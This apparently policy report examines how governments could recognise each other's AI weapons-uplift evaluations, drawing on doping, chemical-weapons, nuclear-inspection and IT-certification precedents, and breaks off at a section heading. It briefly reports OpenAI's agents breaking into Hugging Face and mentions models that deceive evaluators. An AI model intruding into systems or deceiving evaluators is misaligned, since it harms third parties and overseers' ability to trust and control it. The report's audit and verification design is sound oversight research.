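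At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, laboratory staff passed athletes' urine samples through a hole in the wall at night, and Russian security officers opened the supposedly tamper-proof bottles so that the urine could be replaced with clean urine. Later that year the laboratory's director destroyed more than 1,400 stored samples before an inspection by the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA). WADA suspended the laboratory's accreditation in November 2015 and revoked it in April 2016.

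The scheme depended on the laboratory's competence, since staff had to detect the drugs before they could hide them. A proficiency test could not expose the scheme, because the laboratory had no reason to lie about samples that did not come from Russian athletes. An AI institute could likewise report accurately on every reference model but understate the weapons uplift of a model from its own country's leading developer. The temptation would be strongest where the government had invested in the developer or wanted to use its model in the military.

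The best protection against false reporting is for an outsider to repeat part of the work without the institute knowing which part. Bekiroğlu Ataş describes the OPCW recoding samples and sending them to two designated laboratories, so a false report from one would normally conflict with the other's. For AI, a second institute could retest some models if the developer had preserved the exact versions. It could also regrade stored transcripts. An institute that deleted logs before a visit would have to explain why. Foreign auditors would need inspection rights to do any of this, and staff who reported falsification would need legal protection.

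### Who approves AI evaluators now?

Developers mostly choose their own outside evaluators by deciding who gets access. Governments set up national institutes without seeking approval from any foreign or independent body. California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026.

The first, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to open an AI Auditor Registry by 1 January 2029, and auditors will have to register to sell certain AI audits in the state. They must be independent of the companies they audit. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate auditors and remove them from the registry. The law's official summary mentions no test of competence, so registration will show that an auditor has accepted these duties, but not that it can measure anything well.

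California's other law comes closer to designation. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the same agency must set criteria by 1 January 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations" with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must show their qualifications and describe the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical staff, and it must write procedures for suspending approved organisations on grounds including conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity. An approved organisation may take payment from the company it assesses if the payment doesn't depend on the result.

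SB 813 does not require proficiency tests, though the agency could add them when it writes the criteria, and it would be wise to do so. The law also does not require developers to hire an approved organisation. The audits it defines check a company's compliance with state law, which is quite different from measuring weapons uplift. Illinois adopted its own AI audit law, SB 315, in 2026. A foreign government could treat a state's approval as useful evidence about an auditor, but it would still need the US federal government's agreement to rely on American findings under a treaty.

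## What would foreign auditors need to see?

The staff of the Moscow laboratory knew how to test and lied about the results, so a government that relies on a foreign institute needs some way to inspect its work. A British tester would examine what Heron 5 can do, while a British auditor would check whether the American institute followed its protocol when it tested the model, whether the developer gave it enough access, and whether it reported everything it found. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group of AI developers, similarly distinguishes "confirmatory" assessments, which check how a developer ran its own tests and whether they support its conclusions, from assessments that apply independent methods.

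An audit takes less work than a second test, but, like an inspection under Good Laboratory Practice, it can't make up for a poor protocol. Proficiency tests are the way to address weak methods, since audits are better at finding carelessness and deceit.

Whether the institute had enough access is the easiest point to check, because the evidence is mostly paperwork. Auditors would want the institute's contract with the developer, the dates, the exact model version, and a list of the requests the developer refused. A good example is the US nonprofit Transluce's ongoing assessment of some of OpenAI's internal tests. Under the terms set out in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI decides whether to grant each request for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions.

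### A ladder of audit rights

Governments could give foreign auditors any of six rights, listed here from the least to the most intrusive.

| Right | Error or deceit it could catch | Secrets it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Read reports | A skipped test, the wrong threshold, a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support | Few, because the institute can write for foreign readers |
| Read full test logs | Grading mistakes, broken test environments, weak elicitation, altered scores | Weapons knowledge in the questions and answers, company data in the model's raw reasoning |
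| Interview staff | Political pressure, unrecorded tests, unwritten instructions | Intelligence methods, if a threat scenario came from secret sources |
| Witness a test | Staff who can't carry out their own protocol | Techniques for defeating safeguards |
| Choose and rerun a sample of tests | Invented results, faults that the logs don't show | The test questions, and the abilities of an unreleased model |
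| Use the model directly | Abilities that the institute missed or hid | Dangerous help from the model, and the model itself if auditors receive its weights (the numbers it learned in training) |

Readers may be unable to judge even an honest report if its evidence is not public. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal test suites and a survey of how staff used the models. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. For a 2025 review, METR had a high level of access, including internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

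Auditors can learn much more from logs, but there may be too many for them to read themselves. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

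Auditors looking for falsified scores can read much less. Suppose Heron 5 really solves 156 of 400 tasks, or 39%, and the threshold is 35%. To report 34%, the institute has to mark 20 correct answers as failures. If auditors regrade 60 answers chosen at random from all 400, they have a 96% chance of seeing at least one of the 20. If they choose the 60 from the 264 reported failures, the chance rises to 99.5%. One wrong mark could be an honest mistake, so they would have to regrade the rest.

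Auditors can't tell by regrading transcripts whether an institute rewrote them. They would have to rerun tasks and compare success rates instead of single answers, because a model rarely gives the same answer twice. Regrading also won't reveal an experiment that the institute deleted. As a precaution, the institute could send the auditors a hash of each log on the day of the test. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The auditors can learn practically nothing about a log's contents from its hash, but they can use the hashes later to check that they have every log and that nobody has edited one.

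The institute could also withhold the hash, so auditors could ask the developer how many requests its servers received from the institute. If the servers recorded 52,000 requests and the logs contain only 47,000, the institute would need to explain the other 5,000. They may come from runs that crashed, or the institute may have left out the run in which Heron 5 did best.

Interviews can uncover what staff took care not to record. The Moscow scheme became public largely because the laboratory's former director described it to The New York Times in 2016. He had left Russia by then, and an employee still at the institute would risk much more by talking.

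Direct use of the model is the only right that would let auditors look for abilities that the institute never found. But an auditor who spends weeks doing this is repeating the testing that recognition was supposed to make unnecessary. Direct use is also the only right that could make a developer lose control of its model, since nobody can take back a copy of the weights. Governments should reserve it for disputes and occasional random checks, and let auditors work through the institute's computers without receiving the weights.

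### How nuclear inspectors rely on other inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting material from civilian plants to make them. When it began to negotiate with members of the European Community in the early 1970s, Euratom, the Community's nuclear organisation, had been keeping accounts of their nuclear material and inspecting their plants since the early 1960s. The governments didn't want two complete sets of inspections, and the IAEA couldn't simply accept the word of a body that belonged to the countries under inspection.

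Under their 1973 agreement, Euratom would keep the accounts and carry out its own inspections, and the IAEA would verify Euratom's findings, partly by watching its inspectors and partly by taking its own measurements. The better Euratom's system worked, the less the IAEA would need to do. In 1992 the two organisations began to share equipment, training and laboratory work. They also adopted the principle of "one job, one person", so that one inspector could do a task that had previously required one from each side. The IAEA still had to be able to reach its own conclusion about every country.

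Inspectors can do this because nuclear material can be counted. The amount at the start of a period, plus what arrives, minus what leaves, should equal the amount at the end. Inspectors compare records, weigh and sample a random selection of items, and use seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. A plant that hid some material would have to falsify several sets of records and fool the instruments. Comparing a developer's count of server requests with an institute's logs applies the same idea to AI. It is a weaker check because a developer, unlike a set of scales, might help its home government hide something.

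Argentina and Brazil took a different route. In the 1980s both had uranium enrichment programmes outside international inspection, and neither had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1991 they set up a joint inspection agency, the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Brazilian inspectors check Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors check Brazilian ones, so each inspector comes from the country with the strongest reason to look hard. A second agreement that year brought in the IAEA, which coordinates its inspections with ABACC's but draws its own conclusions.

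ABACC shows that neighbours who distrust each other can inspect each other's sensitive nuclear plants, but the rivalry between Argentina and Brazil was already fading when they created it. Both countries had returned to civilian rule, their presidents had toured each other's enrichment sites in the late 1980s, and neither had a nuclear weapon to hide.

Even under this arrangement, Brazil put up panels in 2004 to stop IAEA inspectors from seeing the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant in Resende, saying they contained valuable technology. After months of argument, the IAEA accepted an approach that left the centrifuges covered. Inspectors could see the surrounding pipes and valves and measure the uranium that went in and came out, which was enough to detect diversion. Similarly, an auditor of an AI institute can answer most questions about how the institute ran its tests from the institute's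 own records, and seldom needs to know how the developer built the model.

### Managed access and the inspections nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention has written rules for compromises like the one at Resende. Any member can ask the OPCW, which runs the proficiency tests described earlier, for a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The accused state can't refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

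The accused state can, however, use "managed access" to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit the analysis of samples to whether particular banned chemicals are present. It may also ask inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. A state that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in some other way.

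No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, although the United States has publicly accused other members, including Russia, of violating it. A government that requests one has to present evidence, which may reveal its intelligence sources. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim that they cleared it, and it may ask for an inspection in return. The inspectors are quite likely to find nothing, because the accused state can keep them out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country, which is enough time to clean a small laboratory. Governments have usually preferred less confrontational tools, as when Britain asked the OPCW in 2018 to confirm which nerve agent had been used in Salisbury.

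The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some violations, but nobody can measure that. The OPCW has carried out thousands of routine inspections of declared sites, which involve no accusation. An agreement on AI findings should schedule its audits in advance, as the OECD does with its evaluations of laboratory inspectorates, because auditors who could come only after an accusation might never come. The agreement should also let auditors choose the sample of tests on the day of the audit.

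### What evaluators can see in 2026

No foreign auditor is known to have examined a national AI institute. The closest precedent is the work of outside evaluators inside AI companies, whose terms of access have been changing since September 2026. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI developers with continuing access to model training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as the company's first such partner, and acknowledged that there were no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

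The companies soon began to worry about leaks. On 5 October both were still asking for strict control over what evaluators published, according to Reuters' sources in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (The Indian Express). Other proposals were to have company staff observe evaluators at work and to bar evaluators from working at two developers at once. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

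On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can demand redactions in narrow categories, which METR can publicly dispute, according to a Reuters report published by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

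The evaluator working most directly on weapons risk has much less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio is in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Anthropic has said it would consider expanding SecureBio's access after the review.

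OpenAI followed on 16 November with four outside assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes their subjects as model alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend), safeguards and monitoring. Nothing in the published plans covers weapons uplift. The terms are also stricter than METR's at Anthropic:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons that include security and intellectual property, and it selects the staff whom Apollo may interview.
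- Transluce has six weeks. It can read raw model reasoning and many transcripts, but it can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. A complete version of its report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.
- METR will examine misbehaviour in one large training run, within limits that the two organisations agree.
- Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

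The limits on interviews matter most for detecting deceit. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that no assessor will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly over how they shared information in an outside collaboration, which could make other staff reluctant to talk.

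Redaction limits what readers can do with an evaluator's report, even when the evaluator had excellent access. In November METR published a study, based on internal data and interviews, which found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would help others go faster. A foreign government reading an audit of a weapons finding would often be unable to check the redacted details either, even though there were good reasons to withhold them.

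In the White House accord of September 2026, six US companies agreed to have an independent outsider assess whether their controls work, including those on chemical and biological threats. The accord is voluntary and does not create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Early in December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a first meeting of the responsible board committees by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

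Chinese regulators have legal powers that their American counterparts lack. They can inspect the training data and algorithms behind an AI service offered to the public in mainland China, Poe Zhao told The Indian Express. But no independent evaluator has a right to stay on site while a Chinese developer trains a model. A national framework asks developers to validate safety during training and lists models that deceive evaluators as a risk, but it is only guidance. The rules may also not cover a developer that publishes a model's weights without running a service.

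None of these arrangements gives a foreign government a right to see anything, but they could help one indirectly. If METR had wider access to a model than the American institute did, a British auditor should ask why and check the institute's finding against whatever METR published.

### Would a state open a weapons-related laboratory?

Many officials would say that no state will let foreigners into a laboratory that works on weapons, and there is some evidence for this view. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it feared the protocol would put its biodefence work and its companies' secrets at risk. The convention still has no inspectors.

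But the claim is false as a general rule. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state make small amounts of the most dangerous agents at declared sites, for purposes such as testing protective equipment. OPCW inspectors visit those sites, including Britain's at Porton Down. American and Soviet scientists worked at each other's nuclear test sites in 1988.

AI tests are harder to open to foreign auditors than chemical stocks in one respect. An inspector at Porton Down can check quantities of a chemical without taking any away, but an auditor who reads a transcript in which a model gave dangerous advice will then know that advice. The test questions are also sensitive, because they reveal where a government thinks an amateur would get stuck.

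One option is to show auditors harmless samples under agreed rules. The American institute could test Heron 5 on 300 dangerous questions and 300 harmless ones about ordinary laboratory procedures, using the same software, settings and grading instructions for both. British auditors would read all 300 harmless transcripts. For the dangerous questions, they would get only the hashes, the number of attempts, the settings and the scores. They would do all their reading on the institute's computers and leave their phones outside. The host could remove material from their notes only if it fell into categories both governments had listed beforehand, and the auditors could still say how much the removals had weakened their conclusions.

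The harmless sample would show that the software works and that staff know how to use it, but not that they took the same care with the dangerous questions, because they would know which set the auditors were going to read. Hashes and request counts reduce this problem for automated tests, since auditors can confirm that the same program ran both sets and that no attempts are missing. Auditors would also have to verify separately that the model's safeguards were off, because a model with safeguards on could answer the harmless questions well and refuse the dangerous ones.

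Neither harmless samples nor proficiency tests on stand-in tasks can show whether the institute's specialists graded dangerous answers correctly. The British government would have to send a specialist with clearance to read some of those answers, or take that part of the finding on trust.

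## How would recognition differ between allies, partners and rivals?

The American institute might let a British specialist with security clearance read the dangerous answers behind a finding, but it would be very unlikely to let a Chinese specialist do so. If every member of a recognition agreement had the same rights, those rights would have to be acceptable to the two members that trusted each other least. Governments faced a similar problem when they sought to recognise each other's security certificates for computer products, and they settled on two levels of recognition.

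### A wide agreement on IT security

The Common Criteria are an international standard for judging the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. A laboratory evaluates the product, and a certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), governments recognise one another's certificates, so a buyer in one country can rely on an evaluation from another.

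The Common Criteria website lists 36 members. Half of them, including the United States, Japan, India and Turkey, both issue and accept certificates. The other half, including Britain, Israel, Pakistan and Ukraine, only accept them. China and Russia are not members. Provisional adherents to the OECD's chemicals system also accept data without having their own accepted. That status is meant as a step towards full membership, whereas a Common Criteria member can go on only accepting certificates indefinitely.

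The arrangement contains 18 × 35 = 630 one-way promises, too many to negotiate separately, so the members check issuers together. *302 CCRA-certificate approval* (2025), from the Swedish certification body CSEC, describes the process. Before a country can issue recognised certificates, a foreign audit team visits and follows at least two real certifications. Other members then reassess the country periodically. Following live cases would suit AI institutes well, because the visitors would see how staff handle a difficult model as well as what their manuals require.

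The CCRA and a smaller European agreement, SOG-IS's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Information Technology Security Evaluation Certificates* (2010), both let a government, in similar wording, decline to recognise a product's certificate when it is considering the product to protect classified information, but only for that use. An AI agreement could copy this rule. Britain could accept an American finding on Heron 5 for public sale and still test the model itself before the British army used it. The drafters would have to keep the exception that narrow, because weapons uplift is entirely a national security subject and a general national security exception would let a state refuse any finding it disliked.

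The CCRA's members also reduced what they had to recognise. The Common Criteria have seven evaluation assurance levels (EAL 1 to EAL 7), which show how thoroughly evaluators examined a product, not how secure it is. The 2000 version of the arrangement covered certificates up to EAL 4. The 2014 version lowered the general limit to EAL 2, and members promised to recognise higher levels only for products evaluated against a collaborative protection profile, a set of requirements written by an international technical group for one kind of product. According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, a certificate at EAL 3 or above without such a profile counts as EAL 2 for recognition. Germany's certification authority, BSI, prints the limit on its certificates, according to its *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*.

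The lower limit makes sense because evaluators at higher levels have to use more of their own judgment, and foreign officials cannot easily tell whether they judged well. A shared profile settles many of these judgments in advance.

The AI institutes' International Network has a written guide that covers only automated question sets. A wide agreement could therefore cover automated results now and add other methods as members write protocols for them. Until then, it would cover only the evidence that is least informative about weapons uplift.

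### A smaller group that recognised more

SOG-IS is open only to governments in the European Union and the European Free Trade Association. In 2010 its eight participants agreed to recognise one another's certificates up to EAL 4, and at higher levels for certain kinds of product, called technical domains. The first domain was smart cards and similar devices. An attacker can often get hold of a card and take it apart, so evaluators need special equipment and experience to judge how well it resists attack.

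A certification body could issue recognised certificates above EAL 4 only if it proved additional competence in the relevant technical domain and followed the group's mandatory documents, including a catalogue of attack methods. France, Germany, Britain and the Netherlands qualified for smart cards from the start. Spain qualified only up to EAL 4 but had applied for the smart card domain. Sweden, Finland and Norway had no certification body on the initial list.

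Suppose that in 2015 Germany certified a smart card at EAL 5 without a collaborative protection profile. France had to recognise the whole evaluation, while the United States had to recognise the same evaluation only up to EAL 2.

The French probably trusted the Germans more than the Americans did, but they also shared a method with them and had evidence that the German body could use it. Spain was in the same group but did not get the same treatment. Competence alone was not enough either, because Japan could not have joined the group however good its evaluators were.

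According to ENISA's *EUCC*, the EU has since replaced its members' national schemes with its own, the EUCC, which has issued certificates since February 2025 and has two levels, "substantial" and "high". Certification bodies that issue at the high level must undergo peer assessment at least every five years. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) lets countries outside the EU seek recognition if they have an independent public authority that can investigate and penalise, an independent accreditation body, and the capacity to report previously undetected vulnerabilities. For the high level they also need a public certification authority with equivalent procedures, and a joint mechanism equivalent to the EU's peer assessment.

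The EU's conditions are a better model than a regional club, because any country can try to meet them. But if an AI agreement used them, the British and American AI institutes would not qualify, even for the lower level. Although both have more testing experience than most, neither can investigate or fine a company.

### How far allies have gone in AI

The American and British governments signed a memorandum on testing advanced AI in April 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* describes plans for the two countries' AI safety institutes to build a common approach to testing, run at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model, explore staff exchanges, and share information about the capabilities and risks of AI models. The announcement does not commit either government to accepting the other's results.

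In late 2024 the institutes went beyond the planned exercise and jointly tested two models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Each ran its own tests, and they published the results together. The tests complemented each other, a modest division of labour, but both institutes still tested both models.

Cooperation has been less steady since then. The US institute was the only Network member that did not join the joint exercise of July 2025, and in September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the British institute. Neither government is known to have ended the 2024 memorandum, and Britain is again testing American models before release. But officials in London now know that an ally can cut off access at short notice, and an agreement to rely on American findings would leave them more exposed if that happened again.

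Neither government is known to have accepted the other's result in place of its own test, even informally. Either institute could have skipped a test and cited its partner's work, because neither government requires such tests by law.

Cooperation between Britain and the EU has been mostly a matter of proposals. Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Ahead*, sorted the work of the British institute and the European AI Office into four levels of engagement:

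- collaboration, in which both work on one problem together
- coordination, in which each adapts its work to fit the other's
- communication, in which they only keep each other informed
- separation

One proposal for cooperation between Britain and the AI Office lists mutual recognition of evaluation results as a possibility, but doesn't describe how it would work. It also suggests that the two agree on who tests which systems. Britain could lead on new methods and the most advanced capabilities, while the AI Office worked on standard frameworks and fitting them into regulation.

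Thurnherr and colleagues say that tests needing sensitive information or model access, such as pre-release tests for national security threats, should be done separately. Most weapons-risk tests that matter to another government fall into this group. But the same paper suggests that the British institute's progress on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations could help the AI Office and the companies it regulates. It recommends cooperating on the less sensitive parts, which probably means sharing methods but not the dangerous questions and answers.

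The AI Office is also a regulator, which complicates recognition further. If it wanted to penalise a developer based on a British finding, the developer could demand to see the evidence, which Britain may have promised the developer or an intelligence service not to release. Britain, in turn, would be relying on an office that had run no technical evaluations by March 2025, according to Thurnherr and colleagues, though it took part in the Network's hacking tests that summer.

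They also suggest that, where methods are uncertain, the two bodies interpret the same evaluations separately and compare their conclusions. Methods for measuring weapons uplift are uncertain, so this suggestion counts against recognition for now.

### What can an institute safely share?

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a test for what the British and American institutes should send to the rest of the Network. The two main questions are whether the information is sensitive or proprietary, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or increase risks to national security. If the answer to both is no, the institute should share the information by default. If either answer is yes, the institute should withhold it from the Network, but might still share it with a trusted ally. Unclear cases need individual decisions.

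| Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons about running an institute |
| Decide case by case | Detailed test methods, risk forecasts, results of pre-release tests once the model is out |
| Keep from the Network, perhaps share with an ally | Results before release, access to unreleased models, model weights, reports of cyberattacks on AI companies |

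The last group includes the results a government would need to decide about a model before its release. Thurnherr gives two reasons for caution about sharing them. Companies may stop cooperating with an institute that spreads their information, particularly where the law doesn't require them to provide it. A leaked result could also show competitors or malicious users which abilities are worth pursuing, even if it contained no dangerous instructions.

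If governments followed her advice, most Network members would see findings only after release. Those findings would still be useful for a model that the developer runs on its own servers, because the developer can add safeguards or withdraw it. If anyone can download the model's weights, the developer can't recall the copies, so even a finding that arrives a week after release would be too late. Members outside the inner group would depend on the inner group to stop dangerous releases of such models.

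Thurnherr treats her categories as provisional and says they need to be subdivided. For example, a statement that a model is below the agreed threshold reveals much less than a list of the tasks it solved. Britain might be willing to send Kenya the statement before the model's release but withhold the list.

### A three-tier scheme

Combining this advice with the IT security precedent and the checks described in earlier sections gives a scheme like the one below.

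| | Allies | Partners | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they exchange | Full logs, including dangerous answers, before release | Verdicts before release where the developer agrees, and scores, settings and log hashes afterwards | Test methods, harmless tasks and urgent warnings |
| What they accept | Findings in place of a second test, if the score is well clear of the threshold | Automated scores under a shared protocol, and findings of serious uplift | Agreed measurements of reference models, but no finding in place of a test |
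| What they check | Classified proficiency tests, random retests, samples of dangerous answers | Proficiency tests on harmless tasks, scheduled audits of harmless samples | Joint measurements, with both sides present |
| What can suspend it | A missed danger, a refused audit, blocked access to a model | A failed proficiency test, a missed audit, a leak | Either side's decision, except for the warning channel |

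Partners would accept findings of serious uplift more readily than findings of little uplift, since weak tests rarely produce false alarms. If Singapore found serious uplift in Heron 5, Britain could restrict the model at once and check the details later.

This rule doesn't carry over to rivals, who may have a reason to raise a false alarm. A Chinese finding that an American model is dangerous could be true, or it could be an attempt to delay a competitor's product, so Britain should run its own test. A Chinese finding that a Chinese model is dangerous deserves more belief, because it damages the country that issued it. By the same reasoning, the American finding Britain should trust least is that an American company's new model gives little uplift. Unfortunately, this is also the finding developers most want other countries to recognise, and even allies need to check it.

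Suspension would work differently in each tier because the likely failures differ. Among allies, the main danger is an error in a finding that nobody else checked, or a political decision to cut off access. Among partners, the main danger is more likely to be a decline in competence or a leak. Rivals could walk away for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a trade dispute, so urgent warnings are best kept outside any arrangement that either side can suspend. The United States and China have already agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

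A government would need to judge whether each foreign institute can keep secrets and whether it can test models well. The tiers mostly reflect the ability to keep secrets. To judge testing ability, governments could copy SOG-IS and qualify institutes one subject at a time, so an ally might qualify for cyber tests but not biological ones. Canada is one of Britain's closest partners on AI security, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it had run a model in the Network's published exercises. Canada could see British logs as an ally and wait to issue findings until it had passed a proficiency test. Singapore's institute has run many of those exercises, so its automated scores might deserve more weight than those of some allies.

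### Would the tiers become permanent?

The main argument for tiers is that they would let some countries start sooner. Britain and the United States could begin with a few models while other governments were still debating definitions, and any errors would affect two countries that can retest. A single agreement for everybody would probably come later and commit its members to less, as the CCRA's limit of EAL 2 suggests. The inner group could also write protocols for the wider group to adopt later, just as the EUCC adopted SOG-IS's supporting documents.

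The opposing worry is that the groups would harden into blocs. If the allies accepted one another's findings and tested everyone else's models in full, American developers could sell across the allied countries after one test, while Chinese developers would face several. China could respond by forming its own group, and each group's institutes would then have less reason to show the other how they tested. Even friendly groups can adopt conflicting rules. According to CSEC, Europe's national certification bodies lost the right to issue new certificates under the EU's new scheme after 27 February 2026, and private bodies took over. The CCRA requires government supervision, so its members had to devise a way for the private bodies' certificates to qualify. A private body in Sweden that wants to use the CCRA mark now needs a licence from the Swedish authority, which also reviews each certificate.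 If the authority refuses, the certificate remains valid in the EU without the mark.

Countries without laboratories have a different complaint, that they might join as acceptors and never become issuers. According to Common Criteria's *News and Events*, nine countries joined the CCRA as accepting members between June 2017 and August 2025. Five joined after November 2024, too recently to judge. Of the other four, Poland became an issuer a little over four years after joining, while Ethiopia, Indonesia and Slovakia are still only acceptors. Four cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but they show that promotion is possible and not automatic.

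Some countries accept other countries' certificates without issuing their own. According to Common Criteria, Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019 because it considered evaluating individual products less and less relevant to cybersecurity and saw limited demand for it. New Zealand gave up its issuing status in 2021, after years of running a joint certification authority with Australia. For IT products, this is a reasonable way to save money, since a bad certificate may leave a government with a vulnerable firewall. But a wrong finding on weapons uplift could contribute to many deaths, and a state without its own testers would be unlikely to notice the mistake. Thurnherr also warns that if institutes avoid all duplication, they may create a research "monoculture" in which everyone depends on the same few methods. A scheme in which two institutes issued nearly all the findings would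 have this problem.

Tiered recognition still looks better than waiting for an agreement that treats everyone alike, provided that the conditions for moving up a tier are public and don't depend on geography. An institute that passed, say, three proficiency rounds and a peer assessment in a subject should be able to issue findings on it whatever its government's alliances, even if it never saw another country's classified logs. Small states could also run a joint institute, as Australia and New Zealand did with their certification authority. States that only accept findings should have a say in who may issue them. SOG-IS gave all its participants, including those that issued no certificates, seats on its management committee, and required the consent of every participant to admit a new certification body.

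## What did the 1988 US–Soviet Joint Verification Experiment achieve?

The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment showed that rivals who won't accept each other's findings can still measure something together. American and Soviet scientists set up instruments at each other's nuclear test sites and estimated the size of two explosions. Writers on AI cooperation now treat the experiment as a precedent. Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) cite it as evidence that the superpowers could work together on verification despite intense rivalry, and Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* calls for research on AI agreements in the same spirit.

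The experiment grew out of a dispute over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which President Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974. The treaty banned underground nuclear tests with a yield, or energy, of more than 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments said they were observing the limit from 1976, but the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. In the 1980s the Reagan administration argued that the United States couldn't measure Soviet tests accurately enough to tell whether they had exceeded the limit.

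### Measuring a test from far away

A 150-kiloton explosion sends waves through the ground that stations all over the world can detect. Seismologists average the readings into a magnitude and convert it into a yield with a formula fitted to past explosions of known yield. The American formula came from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara (van der Vink and Paine 1993, *The Politics of Verification*). The unusually hot rock deep under Nevada weakens the waves, but the rock under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, does not. A Soviet test therefore looked larger from abroad than a Nevada test of the same yield. The Americans had seen such an error in 1965, when a formula based on Nevada tests gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska.

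The seismologist Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, put the difference between the Nevada and Soviet sites at 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units for tests in the same type of rock. His own formula for the Soviet site was

magnitude = 4.48 + 0.79 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons).

If the magnitude is 0.3 units too high, the estimated yield is 10^(0.3/0.79) ≈ 2.4 times too large, and if it is 0.4 units too high, the estimate is 3.2 times too large.

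In 1977 the US Air Force's scientific advisers agreed that its estimates of Soviet test yields needed correcting, but they recommended only about half the correction the data suggested because they didn't want to underestimate Soviet tests. On Sykes's figures, this would make a legal Soviet test of 120 kilotons look like one of about 200. Van der Vink and Paine blame the small correction for the US government's repeated accusations of "likely" Soviet violations during the 1980s.

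Officials also misread the uncertainty in seismic estimates. They described the estimates as good to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of estimates of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses then told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really be 300. But a 300-kiloton test would appear to comply with the 150-kiloton limit only about once in 40 times. Lamb (1988) adds in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* that two such tests would both appear to comply only once in 1,600 times. A country could not rely on these errors to hide a violation, since they might just as easily make a 200-kiloton test look like 250.

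The obvious remedy was to learn the true yields of a few Soviet tests and fit the formula to them. The treaty's original protocol required each country to give the other the yields of two tests in each geologically distinct area. But the exchange was due only after ratification, and senators were reluctant to ratify because they doubted the measurements. The two governments finally exchanged such data in June 1988, while preparing the joint experiment.

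### Timing the crushing of a cable

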